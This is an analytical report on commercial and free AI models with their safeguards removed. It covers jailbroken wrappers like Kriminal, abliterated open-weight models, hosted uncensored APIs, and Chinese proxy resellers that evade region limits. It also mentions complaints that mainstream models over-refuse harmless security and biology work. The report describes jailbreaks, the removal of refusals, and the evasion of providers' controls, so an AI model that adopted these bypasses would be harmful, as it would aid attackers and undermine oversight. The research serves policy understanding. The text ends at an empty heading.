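AI companies charge developers by the token, a fragment of a word, so Kriminal's costs depend on the length of its customers' conversations. When xAI opened Grok 3 to developers in April 2025, it charged $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. At those prices, a request of 1,000 tokens with an equally long answer would cost 1.8 cents, roughly a third of what a subscriber pays per message. A faster version, which Kriminal's code also lists, cost $5 and $25, or 3 cents for the same exchange. xAI's prices may have changed since, and long conversations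 cost more because the software usually resends the earlier messages with each new one. Still, the operators probably make money on short exchanges, and they keep the whole fee for messages that subscribers never send.

It is harder to believe that they have many paying customers. The site lists more than 2,300 active users and more than 18,400 messages sent, though neither count is verified. That is about eight messages per user, while the cheapest paid plan allows 200 a month. Most of these users, if they exist, have probably tried the free plan and left. At the full price of 10 cents each, 18,400 messages would be worth $1,840.

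### What Kriminal's suppliers can see

Each of Kriminal's suppliers sees a different part of the business. xAI receives the text of requests sent to Grok, but they come through one account and it does not know who the subscribers are. OpenRouter sees the requests it passes to other models, such as Mistral's and Meta's. The search company sees only searches. Cloudflare sees traffic between the website and its visitors, and the payment company sees that someone has paid but not what they bought. ThreatDown argues that this makes Kriminal resilient, because closing it would take about a dozen separate complaints to companies that each know only part of what it does.

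This is right about closing the whole business, but the suppliers differ more in what they can detect than it suggests. xAI is in a much better position than the others because it could look for the block of instructions that Kriminal adds to every request, even if it knew nothing about the website or its customers. The other suppliers would have less reason to be suspicious unless they pooled what they see. A supplier that became suspicious could visit the public website, look through its code as ThreatDown did, and find its own name there.

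xAI would not have to prove a crime before closing the account. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) notes that Grok's rules, updated five days before ThreatDown published its findings, forbid both jailbreaking and reselling the model's output. On August 19, xAI had not said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts behind Kriminal, and no supplier seems to have announced anything since. It may have closed accounts quietly.

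The case of Poison Claude, the reseller of discounted access to Anthropic's models, suggests that a supplier's response can be partial. After researchers reported the reseller, Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the service's main website but apparently declined to act against the separate address that handled customers' requests, according to The Hacker News.

Even if xAI cut Kriminal off, the operators could move their customers to another model through OpenRouter. Subscribers might notice that the answers had changed, but they wouldn't necessarily know why.

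### Luciferus

Luciferus appears to avoid this dependence on a model provider. Sophos researchers found it advertised on the hacking forum Exploit on August 24, 2026. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the account that advertised it had joined the forum in April and had published 21 posts. The seller presented the service as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. If it runs an open-weight model on the seller's own machines, a provider's fixes cannot break it.

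The advertisement says that Luciferus runs on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, but Sophos could not verify this. Its researchers attributed the model, with low confidence, to Alibaba's Qwen. If they are right, Luciferus is a paid service built on a free model, and someone presumably had to remove that model's refusals first.

Even the prices are uncertain. The forum advertisement lists three plans at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the service's own website lists three differently named plans at $22, $34.75 and $47.14. Sophos does not explain the difference. The website's prices might be newer, or the seller might charge forum members more. A buyer could also take the mismatch as a warning.

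Only the forum advertisement mentions the private model trained on the buyer's own data. It would run on computers reserved for the buyer, who could also control how much text the model considers at once and how varied its answers are. This is the clearest case of a criminal service advertising custom fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would go further than a jailbreak because it can give a model new knowledge or habits as well as make it more willing to answer. Fraudsters, for instance, might want a model that imitates their most successful messages.

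The offer is technically plausible, because many lawful companies fine-tune open-weight models for clients, and a seller who already runs such a model would mainly need data and computing power. But nobody has shown that Luciferus has delivered a private model. Buying one would also require a criminal to give sensitive material to an anonymous seller, and Sophos could not verify the advertisement's privacy promises.

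Sophos confirmed only that its researchers got source code from the cheapest plan for a simple program to control someone's computer remotely, with an explanation in Russian. This supports the claim that Luciferus answers such requests, but without a test of the code, it does not show that the answers are any good. The tests of 2023 showed that a chatbot can comply with a request and still answer it badly.

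### How much criminals use these products

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, doubt that such products have made much difference to cybercrime. All three are affiliated with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which has collected more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Their title refers to two possible futures: a "Stand-Alone Complex", in which AI agents would let one person do the work of a criminal gang, and "vibercrime", in which chatbots would make coding easier but leave the business of cybercrime largely unchanged.

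Their study appeared in March 2026. They gathered every thread in the collection that started after the beginning of November 2022 and mentioned AI or a well-known AI product, which came to 97,895 threads by December 2025. They used software to sort the threads by topic and tracked each topic's popularity over time. Two of them also read about 3,200 threads closely, and one read more than 20,000 others. The researchers later extended the data to July 10, 2026.

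Talk of what researchers call "Dark AI", meaning chatbots sold or shared as free of safeguards, has declined since early 2024. It was never very common, and fewer than 25 threads discussed WormGPT at any one time. Most people who posted about these products wanted free access, speculated about the future of hacking or complained that the tools could not write working code without expert help. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used them to learn or to build something that worked.

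Hughes and colleagues offer several reasons. Beginners can already get ready-made attack programs, which are more useful to them than AI-written code they can't fix. Many newcomers join forums for company and status, which a chatbot cannot give them. Skilled programmers do benefit from AI, but they mostly ask ordinary coding questions that mainstream chatbots will answer. When one widely reported criminal service closed, its self-described developers called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said anyone could do as well with a public jailbreak.

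The researchers' later data show a large shift in 2026 towards Claude rather than criminal chatbots. Forum members began using it for general programming at about the same time as legitimate companies did. Jailbreaking remained a major concern, and its methods became more elaborate. Fraud by people pretending to resell access to Claude also increased.

Two other sources broadly agree. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) analysed more than 160 conversations on cybercrime forums over seven months and saw growing curiosity about AI, but Hughes and colleagues summarise the results as showing very little successful use of custom-made criminal products. One of the three researchers works for Flare, a security company, so academics' distance from the industry does not explain the finding. Sophos' *At the Moment, Adversaries are Skeptical of AI for Cybercrime* (2023) had already reported doubts among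 some criminals during the first wave of these services.

Security companies now describe a busier market. Trend Micro wrote at the end of 2025 that the market was thriving and showed no signs of slowing down, though new brands no longer appeared every week. Dave Tyson of Apollo Information Systems told The Record that the dark web had hundreds of uncensored models. Besides Kriminal and Luciferus, criminals have been offered MessiahGPT, which the company Trellix found and *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) reported in August 2026. SiliconANGLE says that the market has expanded quickly and cites the thousands of models with their safeguards removed on the public website Hugging Face, but many people who download those are not criminals.

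These companies sell protection against the threat, so they have a commercial reason to make it look large. ThreatDown's article on Kriminal ends with an advertisement for a report that tells readers they have six months to prepare. The companies' technical work is still worth taking seriously, and it often makes the products look less impressive. ThreatDown showed that Kriminal was mostly Grok with extra instructions, and Trend Micro showed that claims about Xanthorox's own machines were probably false. Their statements about growth are weaker, because the companies count brands, advertisements or models rather than paying customers.

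The academic evidence has gaps too. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, so they could not see private groups. Open Measures research reported by IT Brew suggests that much of the selling may have moved to Telegram, and a customer who finds Kriminal through Google doesn't need to visit a forum. When the researchers checked the software that sorted the threads against forum sections devoted to AI, they found it had failed to assign 44% of the threads to any topic. Their data end in July 2026, before the reports on Kriminal, Luciferus and MessiahGPT.

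A decline in discussion of criminal chatbots could mean that they failed, or that they work and users no longer need advice. Hughes and colleagues found a steady fall in talk about using AI to write articles for spam websites, and they suggest the second explanation for it. But spammers had first shared methods and reported successes, whereas hardly anyone reported success with Dark AI. Hughes and colleagues also argue that a useful product would have led to a visible trade in guides, add-ons and related services, and they did not find one. This makes failure the more likely explanation for the forums they studied, though not for buyers who never post there.

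Both sides could be right, because a seller needs very little to open a service like Kriminal, so new names can keep appearing even if each has few customers and soon loses most of them. Kriminal's own numbers are consistent with this. There is better evidence that such products keep appearing than that they are widely or successfully used.

### Whether safeguards create the demand

The disagreement extends to how well mainstream models' safeguards work. Hughes and colleagues found that safeguards make large-scale misuse by beginners noticeably harder. After late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Some switched to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working, but found them slower and much less capable.

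Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which draws on cases in which the company's researchers observed attackers using AI, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Most of these attackers needed no sophisticated technique, because the model accepted their assurance that they had permission. In one case, a model refused and the attacker switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task. But Talos observed people who had already got as far as an attack. Beginners who gave up after a few refusals are more likely to appear in the forum data, complaining that nothing works.

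If jailbreaks stop working within a week, a service that keeps finding new ones has something to sell. Effective safeguards could therefore increase demand for products like Kriminal, even while reducing misuse overall. Sophos' *Devil's advocate* says that uncensored services lower the technical barrier to cybercrime. They do make answers easier to get, but for many beginners, knowing what to do with an answer seems to be harder than getting one.

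Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of safeguards by tracking the prices of services that get around them. They were writing about fake nude images, but the idea also applies to chatbots. If safeguards became harder to defeat, sellers' costs should rise, and they should raise their prices. So far the prices show no clear trend. Monthly subscriptions ran from about $65 to $199 in 2023, while Xanthorox asked $300 in 2025 and Kriminal started at $12.99 in 2026. These products differ too much in quality and message limits for a fair comparison, and some sellers never delivered anything.

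## Open-weight models with refusals removed: free copies and paid access

People who want a chatbot that refuses nothing can get one for free instead of paying the sellers of Kriminal or Luciferus. People can remove the refusals from an open-weight model cheaply, and automated tools now do it in minutes. Many share the stripped models on Hugging Face, a public website for AI models. According to ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026), a criminal might prefer a stripped model to GhostGPT, a criminal subscription service. GhostGPT costs about $50 a week and sends every request through a provider that can record it or cut off access. A stripped model on the criminal's own computer is free, and no provider sees the requests.

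### How many stripped models there are

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a story by the American broadcaster NPR on WXXI News. In July, ThreatDown counted 6,644 models using a broader search. Its researchers looked for five labels that publishers use to advertise a lack of refusals, such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered", and found 15,865 uploads before merging copies of the same model. NPR's count covers only one family of methods, and NPR does not explain how it treated copies.

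Both counts rely on the names publishers give their models. They omit models that had their refusals removed but aren't labelled that way, and they may include some that still refuse requests, because ThreatDown did not test whether the labels were accurate.

The Financial Times investigated models with refusals removed, working with Alice, a company that tests AI models for their developers. The Insider, a Russian news site, summarises the results, published in May. People had used one free program to make over 3,500 such models, which had been downloaded more than 13 million times in total. Both figures come from the program's author, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who benefits if it looks popular. The journalists used the program to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without special hardware. The altered model then answered questions about a poison that the original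 had refused to answer.

In the 30 days to July 4, ThreatDown recorded 22 million downloads of the 6,644 models it counted. For comparison, OpenAI's unmodified gpt-oss-120b alone has more than three million a month. The number of users is probably well below 22 million, but nobody knows by how much. One person may try several compressed versions of a model before finding one that fits their computer, and a company's server may fetch the same files every time it restarts. On the other hand, a single download can supply an app with thousands of users, and Hugging Face's figures leave out copies that people pass on or get from other sites.

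Finding out what people do with the models is even harder, because the models work without an internet connection. NPR had only anecdotes about their use. Several people on X said they had made pornography with abliterated models. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research an attack on a building in the United States, and someone on a cybercrime forum recommended Weidmann's program to a person who wanted to make scam calls. These cases show that some people with violent or criminal aims are interested in the models, but not how common such people are or whether the models helped them.

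### Where the models come from

The most thorough study of these models, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), predates the recent growth. The researchers searched Hugging Face for what they call uncensored models. The site already held more than 700,000 language models, too many to install and test individually, and many had incomplete descriptions. The researchers therefore looked at how models were related. A model's page often states which older model and training data it came from, and a model fine-tuned from an uncensored one on harmful text is probably uncensored too.

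The researchers trained a program to identify uncensored models, using 1,218 models known to be uncensored and 1,218 that had safeguards. In tests on these known models, it was correct about 99% of the time. They then applied it to 17,104 candidates and found 11,598 uncensored models as of July 2025. The number of new uncensored models per month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

This total is larger than ThreatDown's, although it is a year older, because Lin and colleagues counted compressed copies separately and used a wider definition that included models whose developers had never trained them to refuse. The most downloaded model in the study, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that nobody had stripped. Ten models, including three versions of Mistral-7B and three of GPT-Neo, another general-purpose family, account for nearly half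 of the study's downloads. The download figures are therefore a poor measure of demand for stripped models.

The table shows how people made the models. The researchers compared the methods by asking 55 harmful questions of 12 models made with each one, and of the original models they came from.

| Method | Models found | Questions the earlier model answered | Questions the new model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
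| Training or fine-tuning on selected data | 1,620 | 21% | 78% |
| Abliteration | 548 | 13% | 68% |
| Merging several models, at least one of them uncensored | 744 | 62% | 66% |
| Compression | 8,647 | 72% | 68% |

Only the methods in the first two rows remove many refusals. People who compress a model usually start with one that is already uncensored, so about three-quarters of the models in the study are repackaged versions of others. Abliteration was still uncommon because the study predates the program that automated it.

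The percentages in the last two columns probably understate how often the models complied. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of 227 typical refusal phrases, so a full answer that began with a warning could count as a refusal.

### What people build on them

Lin and colleagues also looked for applications that use these models. They narrowed 853 web services advertised as uncensored to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text. They could identify the models behind 65 of these, and 52 used at least one uncensored open-weight model. Sexual role-play was the most common purpose, with 37 services. Fifteen offered general uncensored chat, ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and eight offered sexual or violent stories. Some services did more than one of these.

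Most of the 52 services charged money, and 37 also offered closed models or models with safeguards. Nearly half used an uncensored model whose licence forbids commercial use. The developers of the original models may therefore have a claim against some of the services, although it would concern the licence rather than what the services produce.

The clearest example is Muah.AI, a service for erotic role-play. It had about 14,000 active users, according to its Discord channel, and charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month. It ran two versions of Dolphin, the family of models with safeguards removed that Venice.ai also uses, and renamed them so that customers would not recognise them. Lin and colleagues write that many users pay, but the firm evidence is 183 accounts whose owners mentioned buying a membership. Some users created characters for role-play about child sexual abuse. Muah.AI has rules against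 this and had begun to remove such characters, but users found ways to disguise them.

The researchers call sexual role-play and storytelling malicious and describe them as cybercrime, along with hacking and writing malicious code. This is misleading, because erotic fiction about adults is legal in many countries. Only ten of the 43 services they count as malicious offer hacking or malicious code.

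On the code-sharing site GitHub, they found 229 free programs that use uncensored models, and they say most have harmless purposes. Only 32 of 16,106 listings from three criminal forums concerned uncensored models. About 20 of these advertised products such as WormGPT, and in the rest experienced users explained how to build a private substitute. This fits the finding of Hughes and colleagues that criminals on open forums talk about these tools less than security companies suggest. But even a few people writing such explanations could matter, because they give away what others are trying to sell.

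### How stripped models behave

More recent tests have found that stripped models refuse almost no dangerous requests. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports a test by Alice, a company Orr co-founded, which used Weidmann's program on six models. Its researchers then gave the original and altered versions 110 dangerous requests about subjects such as malware, phishing and chemical weapons. The altered versions complied with 96% to 100% of them. Nvidia's Nemotron refused every request before the change and none afterwards. Orr concludes that strong refusal training does not make a model harder to strip. The results support this for the six models, but Alice sells services meant to make AI safer, and its test measured whether the models complied, not whether their answers were correct.

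Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to keep terrorists from using the internet, has compared models with their refusals removed with a wider range of others. In the first run of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026, it gave 27 models (four closed and 23 open-weight) requests for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 responses. The requests came in three versions: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and with a claim to be doing research.

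The two models with their refusals removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across the whole test, models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content anyway. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when requests mentioned research instead of a harmful purpose, although the technical content was the same. About a third of all responses gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack, beyond what an ordinary web search would have provided.

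These results make the stripped models look less exceptional than their scores alone would. People who lie about their purpose can often get help from a model that still has its safeguards. The safest models in the test included both a closed one, Claude, and an open-weight one, Falcon3 from Abu Dhabi. A stripped model helps more reliably because the user does not have to think of a lie or try again after a refusal. NPR's story also describes a danger that tests of single answers cannot measure. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, worries that stripped models encourage users as well as inform them, and that a cheerful assistant might draw an isolated person further into a plan.

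The pilot covered two of the thousands of stripped models, and they cannot represent the rest because different people make these models with varying skill. Tech Against Terrorism tested only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse it has identified. Each request was a single question without follow-ups, so a persistent user would probably get more out of the models that refused. Follow-ups would matter less for the stripped models, which refused little. The scores also do not measure the quality of the stripped models' answers.

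That question matters because removing refusals can damage a model. *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, a comparison that a community member posted on Hugging Face, covers altered versions of one of Google's small Gemma 4 models. The most popular version had roughly two million downloads, 36 times as many as the next. It scored about 21 percentage points lower than the original on a test of school mathematics and 14 points lower on following instructions, and it sometimes returned nothing. It also complied with only 72% of harmful requests. Another version kept almost all of the original's abilities. The damage therefore depends on who did the work, and users cannot judge quality from popularity. The largest models are less well tested, although researchers have experimented with removing refusals from Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters.

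### Why people give them away

Many suppliers believe that AI companies have no right to decide what a model may discuss. Eric Hartford, the former Microsoft engineer who makes Dolphin, defended this view in 2023 by comparing the model to a toaster, a car and a knife. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," he wrote. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* reports that he thinks that ChatGPT reflects American popular culture and progressive politics, and that no single set of values could suit everyone. It adds that he accepts restrictions but wants whoever runs a service to choose them, so that a Catholic charity and an abortion provider can each have a model that suits its work.

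Weidmann similarly objects that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, which in his view creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also argues that governments and large companies will have unrestricted models in any case. If nobody else may use them, he told NPR, AI will lock in the existing power structure forever. He considers criminal use a consequence of AI models being tools.

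The suppliers' best argument is that AI models are becoming a common way to find information, and a refusal can keep an adult from a lawful subject without explanation or appeal. The companies that write the rules have commercial and political reasons to be cautious, and their users had no say in those rules. With an open-weight model, users can set their own rules without telling anyone what they want to ask.

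This is persuasive for politics, sex, religion and medicine, on which adults reasonably disagree. It is much weaker for instructions that help someone attack other people, because the victims had no say either. Hartford leaves restrictions to the service provider, but someone who downloads a model is both provider and user, so no one else sets them. When 404 Media's reporter asked one of Hartford's models about suicide, it first gave a helpline number, but it described methods when the reporter insisted. The argument from ownership is also stronger for changing one's own copy than for publishing the result for strangers. Weidmann could reply that without public tools, only experts would have this freedom.

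It may be possible to remove censorship without removing every refusal. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) announces versions of two Chinese models that answer fully on censored topics. The company says they will help researchers and journalists, and claims they still refuse harmful requests. If this works, objecting to political censorship does not by itself justify publishing a model that also helps with phishing. But Multiverse has to decide which refusals are censorship and which are safeguards, and Hartford and Weidmann do not want a company to make that decision.

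A more ordinary motive for suppliers is reputation. Hugging Face shows downloads and "likes", and GitHub users can star projects. Orr reports that by April 2026 Weidmann's program had 17,800 stars and had topped GitHub's list of trending projects. Speed also brings prestige, and Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The Gemma comparison attributes the damaged version's success partly to a well-known jailbreaker's online following and partly to the story that an AI agent had built it by itself. Reputation can also lead to paid work, as when Venice.ai commissioned a model from Hartford.

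Some people are mainly curious. The Gemma comparison examined which parts of the model each version had changed and found that several supposedly separate versions were identical or nearly so. Such work resembles the way hobbyists take apart other software, and it can help people who want to make refusals harder to remove.

Donors have also funded suppliers. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave Hartford a grant for the computing he needed for Dolphin, and took no stake. Hartford said the firm's only say in the project was whether he should thank it when he released the model. Suppliers need donors less now, because abliteration does not require the expensive training that early versions of Dolphin did.

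A few suppliers use the models in their own work. World Wide Technology, an American IT company, has published an abliterated version of Alibaba's Qwen under the name of its cyber range, where security staff practise against simulated attacks. Alice warns about the spread of models without safeguards, but its chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told NPR that they can help with catching criminals and cybersecurity research.

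### What the hosting sites allow

NPR pointed out that people get abliterated models from Hugging Face and GitHub, mainstream websites that software developers use every day. US congressman Andy Ogles had described such software as available on "kind of the black market" after seeing a demonstration of the models in April 2026.

Lin and colleagues consider uploading uncensored models a breach of Hugging Face's content policy, but they say the site does not block such models in advance and acts only when users report them. Of the 11,598 models they found, 1,916 (about 17%) carried a label saying they were not for all audiences. The researchers count this label as moderation, but it only warns visitors and leaves the files available, so it does little to prevent misuse.

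Hugging Face tolerates most models with their refusals removed. People publish thousands of them there under names that advertise the missing refusals, and the site's search finds them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised by NPR, hosting sites can restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes. Such a restriction is easier to apply to a model trained on phishing messages than to a general chatbot that has only lost its refusals. The report also says that legitimate and malicious uses can be hard to tell apart once a model is public.

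The research group AI Forensics has also criticised Hugging Face's enforcement for image models. According to ThreatCluster's summary of the findings, *Hugging Face Hosts AI Models Enabling Non-Consensual Deepfakes*, the group says that the site has rules against harmful content but too few measures to enforce them. It recommends filtering requests and the resulting images. Such filters could work for models that visitors can use on the site, but they would not affect anyone who downloads a model.

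GitHub hosts the programs that remove refusals rather than the finished models. It has left Weidmann's program available, and by April other users had made 1,781 copies of the program's code on the site. Removing it would be a difficult decision for GitHub, because some people use the same code to study refusals and others use it to get rid of them.

Existing models would remain available even if both sites changed their rules. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had already spread to five other platforms. Weidmann told NPR that he is preparing for a possible ban on abliterated models and wants to keep his program available. A ban would still make these models harder to find for people who search only the best-known site, including the security trainers, novelists and researchers who use them lawfully. The people most determined to cause harm would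 have the strongest reason to look elsewhere.

### Abliteration.ai

People who download a stripped model from Hugging Face still need a computer that can run it. Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, California, runs the model for its customers. In September 2026, Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reported that the company had begun offering a modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released a month earlier by the Chinese company Z.ai. Customers can use it through a website or connect their own software to it. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) notes that customers cannot download the modified weights, so the company makes money by charging for access.

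Abliteration.ai had already rented out an earlier model. *abliterated-model*, a page on the company's website, lists a price of about $5 per million tokens and reports that the model refused three of 100 harmful requests in a test. At that price, a 1,000-token request with an equally long answer would cost about one cent, whereas Kriminal's subscribers pay at least five cents per message.

The company says that its method leaves GLM-5.3's other abilities unchanged. That would be a better result than the popular version of Gemma 4 achieved, and the company has a commercial reason to claim it. GLM-5.3 may also have had few refusals to remove, since Z.ai's previous version, GLM-5.2, refused nothing in SaferAI's tests. If GLM-5.3 is similar, customers are paying mainly to use a capable model on someone else's computers, and for the provider's promise not to object to how they use it.

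Abliteration.ai markets itself to organisations more than to private users. Its homepage, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, lists security testers, teams that remove abuse from online platforms, AI researchers and government contractors as its customers. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a co-founder named Devon argued that defenders need to imitate attackers to work as fast as possible. A company has to attack its own systems to learn whether they can withstand an attack, and a team that builds a phishing filter needs many examples of phishing messages. Mainstream models may refuse to help with either task.

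The complaint about excessive refusals has some support. Gizmodo reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers said it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. SaferAI had the same problem with Claude Opus 4.7. Such refusals slow defenders down and can push careful users towards providers with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* acknowledges that a blocked request does not in itself mean that the customer has broken the rules, and lets some customers in sensitive fields apply for adjusted safeguards.

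The number of complaints does not show how often mainstream models refuse harmless work. A provider cannot always tell a harmless request from a dangerous one, because a security tester and a thief may ask for the same program. A model that refuses such requests to avoid the risk of assisting a crime also blocks useful work. Abliteration.ai avoids most of these wrongful refusals by accepting nearly all of that risk.

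The company's argument about attackers is strongest if they already have models as good as the one it rents out. They do have small stripped models, which anyone can run at home. It is less clear that they have large ones such as GLM-5.3, because few individual criminals have the machines to run them. Renting a large stripped model to anyone gives defenders a better tool, but it may also give that tool to attackers who could not have run it themselves. SC Media reports that some security companies find such services valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models for the purpose.

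### The company's limits and its critics

An Abliteration.ai spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's models will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, and that they cannot make images or video. The company is also working on measures to prevent violence, according to SC Media, but as of September it had not introduced robust identity checks.

Its main answer to concerns about misuse is a set of controls that customers can configure. For each request, the customer's rules can allow it, refuse it, rewrite it, remove private information or pass it to a person for review. The homepage sums this up as "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." These controls would help a company that offers a chatbot to the public keep its own users from abusing it. They do not restrain a malicious customer, who can leave them off, and the founders' launch announcement on Product Hunt, a website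 for new technology products, describes them as optional. This is close to Hartford's idea of letting the service provider choose the restrictions, except that the company passes the choice on to its customers.

The company also keeps little information that could reveal misuse later. *Data Handling at abliteration.ai* (2026) states that by default the company does not store customers' requests, any images they submit or the model's answers. It keeps the time and length of each request, error codes and billing records. If customers use the optional controls, it also records each decision, but not the text. A business with confidential security problems has good reason to want this policy, but it would also appeal to someone planning a crime. Microsoft, by comparison, keeps Azure requests for up to 30 days.

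Critics have also objected to the business itself. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert quoted by SC Media, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, warned of a grey market in which other companies offer the same model without its safeguards. Venice.ai, Muah.AI and many smaller services already made up such a market, but Abliteration.ai is unusually open about what it sells. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, found it alarming that US companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation, and that US technology helps them do it.

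The critics cite no crime committed with Abliteration.ai's help. However, the service stores no requests and has weak identity checks, so such a crime might be hard to discover. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that the service is safe.

### What renting changes

For misuse, the main difference between a hosted model and a downloaded one is capability. An ordinary laptop can run only a small model, and the damage to the popular Gemma 4 version suggests that free copies can also be unreliable. A subscriber to a hosted service can use a much larger model that someone else maintains. In the summer of 2026, Tech Against Terrorism warned about a service that would let anyone with an account use a powerful model with its refusals removed. It expected such a service to come from a country with permissive laws, but Abliteration.ai operates from California.

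A hosted service also makes it easier to build products for others. Abliteration.ai made its system compatible with software written for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so a developer can switch with little effort. This will be convenient for lawful businesses, but it would also help the operators of a criminal wrapper. If Kriminal used such a service instead of Grok, its operators would no longer need a jailbreak. Luciferus may already rent out a stripped model in a similar way, but its sellers are anonymous.

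A rented model is easier to oversee than a downloaded one. Abliteration.ai handles every request to its model, so it can block the subjects it has ruled out. It can also close accounts, and if it adds protection against violence, the change can apply to all its customers at once. Nobody can do that for the copies people have downloaded from Hugging Face. The company also has a known address, a payment system and suppliers, so courts, police and business partners can deal with it directly.

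Its policies remove much of this advantage. If the police connected an account to a crime, the company could probably tell them when and how much the customer had used the service and how they had paid, but not what they had asked. The records of time and length might reveal a customer reselling access, since the volume would be unusually high. But a security firm producing thousands of training examples could look much the same, and without the text the company could not easily tell the two apart afterwards.

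It could improve this by checking its customers' identities, without storing the contents of their requests. The security firms and government contractors it hopes to attract can usually prove their identity, and many already have to do so for other suppliers, so a check would inconvenience them little. It would deter some people who want privacy for harmless reasons. Others would go back to free downloads, but they would be limited to models their own computers could run.

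## Disguised access for sale: proxy resellers of Claude and other closed models

Many customers use proxy resellers because the provider does not sell its model where they live or because they want to pay less than the provider charges, not because they object to the model's refusals. The best-documented market is in China, where developers call such a service a transfer station (中转站).

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a transfer station as a server outside China that forwards customers' requests to a company such as Anthropic. Anthropic sees a request from an account in a permitted country, and the answer returns by the same route. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, so they don't need a foreign bank card. They also don't need a VPN to appear to be in another country.

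The customers include professors, students, hobbyists and programmers. For *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng interviewed Liu Xiaopai, who runs an image-making service with four employees and usually needs the allowance of six or seven of Anthropic's Max subscriptions. Liu said that for a while, an OpenAI model failed to solve about five of his problems a week, while Claude failed to solve one. He buys whole accounts, which other sellers offer alongside transfer stations.

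The trade is fairly open. According to The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of one Beijing office building said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude. Chinese rules require AI services to register. Transfer stations generally don't, but Qian writes that the authorities rarely punish small ones and have little interest in stopping Chinese developers from using American models.

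### Transfer stations and open aggregators

Qian writes that a transfer station sounds functionally identical to an open aggregator such as OpenRouter, the American company through which Kriminal reached some of its models. However, OpenRouter has agreements with providers and tells customers where it sends their requests. A transfer station exists to get around a provider's rules, and usually neither the provider nor the customer knows who runs it.

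*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a "shadow API" as a service that sells access through its own credentials, bypasses a provider's regional limits and does not disclose where requests go. Individuals without verifiable identities ran 15 of the 17 such services the researchers found, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results, leaving customers with nobody to ask for a refund.

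If someone misuses a model through OpenRouter, the model's provider can at least ask OpenRouter which customer was responsible. With a transfer station, the provider may not realise that the account holder is reselling access.

### Who supplies whom

Most people in this market handle only one or two stages. Account suppliers register or buy accounts in bulk, using phone numbers, payment cards and identities bought from other sellers. The operator of the transfer station pools these accounts, replaces those that Anthropic closes, and collects payment. Some customers use the service themselves, while others buy access wholesale and resell it through Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. Qian argues that this division of labour makes the trade hard to stop, because closing one transfer station leaves its suppliers and customers in place.

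Setting up a proxy reseller takes little technical work. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* (2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru scanned the internet for relay servers and confirmed 10,867 in eight days. Nearly all of them ran one of two free programs by the same developer. The newer program includes customer accounts and billing. Its public page lists 26 commercial sponsors, including 15 that sell access to AI models through relays and two that sell accounts.

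Team Cymru's count of servers later rose from 10,867 to more than 80,000, though the rise may reflect longer searching more than growth. The count is the best evidence of the trade's size, but it doesn't show how many businesses or customers are involved, and some of the servers may belong to people who share accounts with a few friends. In one group that the company examined closely, over 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, or about 13 addresses per relay.

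### How one yuan can buy a dollar's worth of tokens

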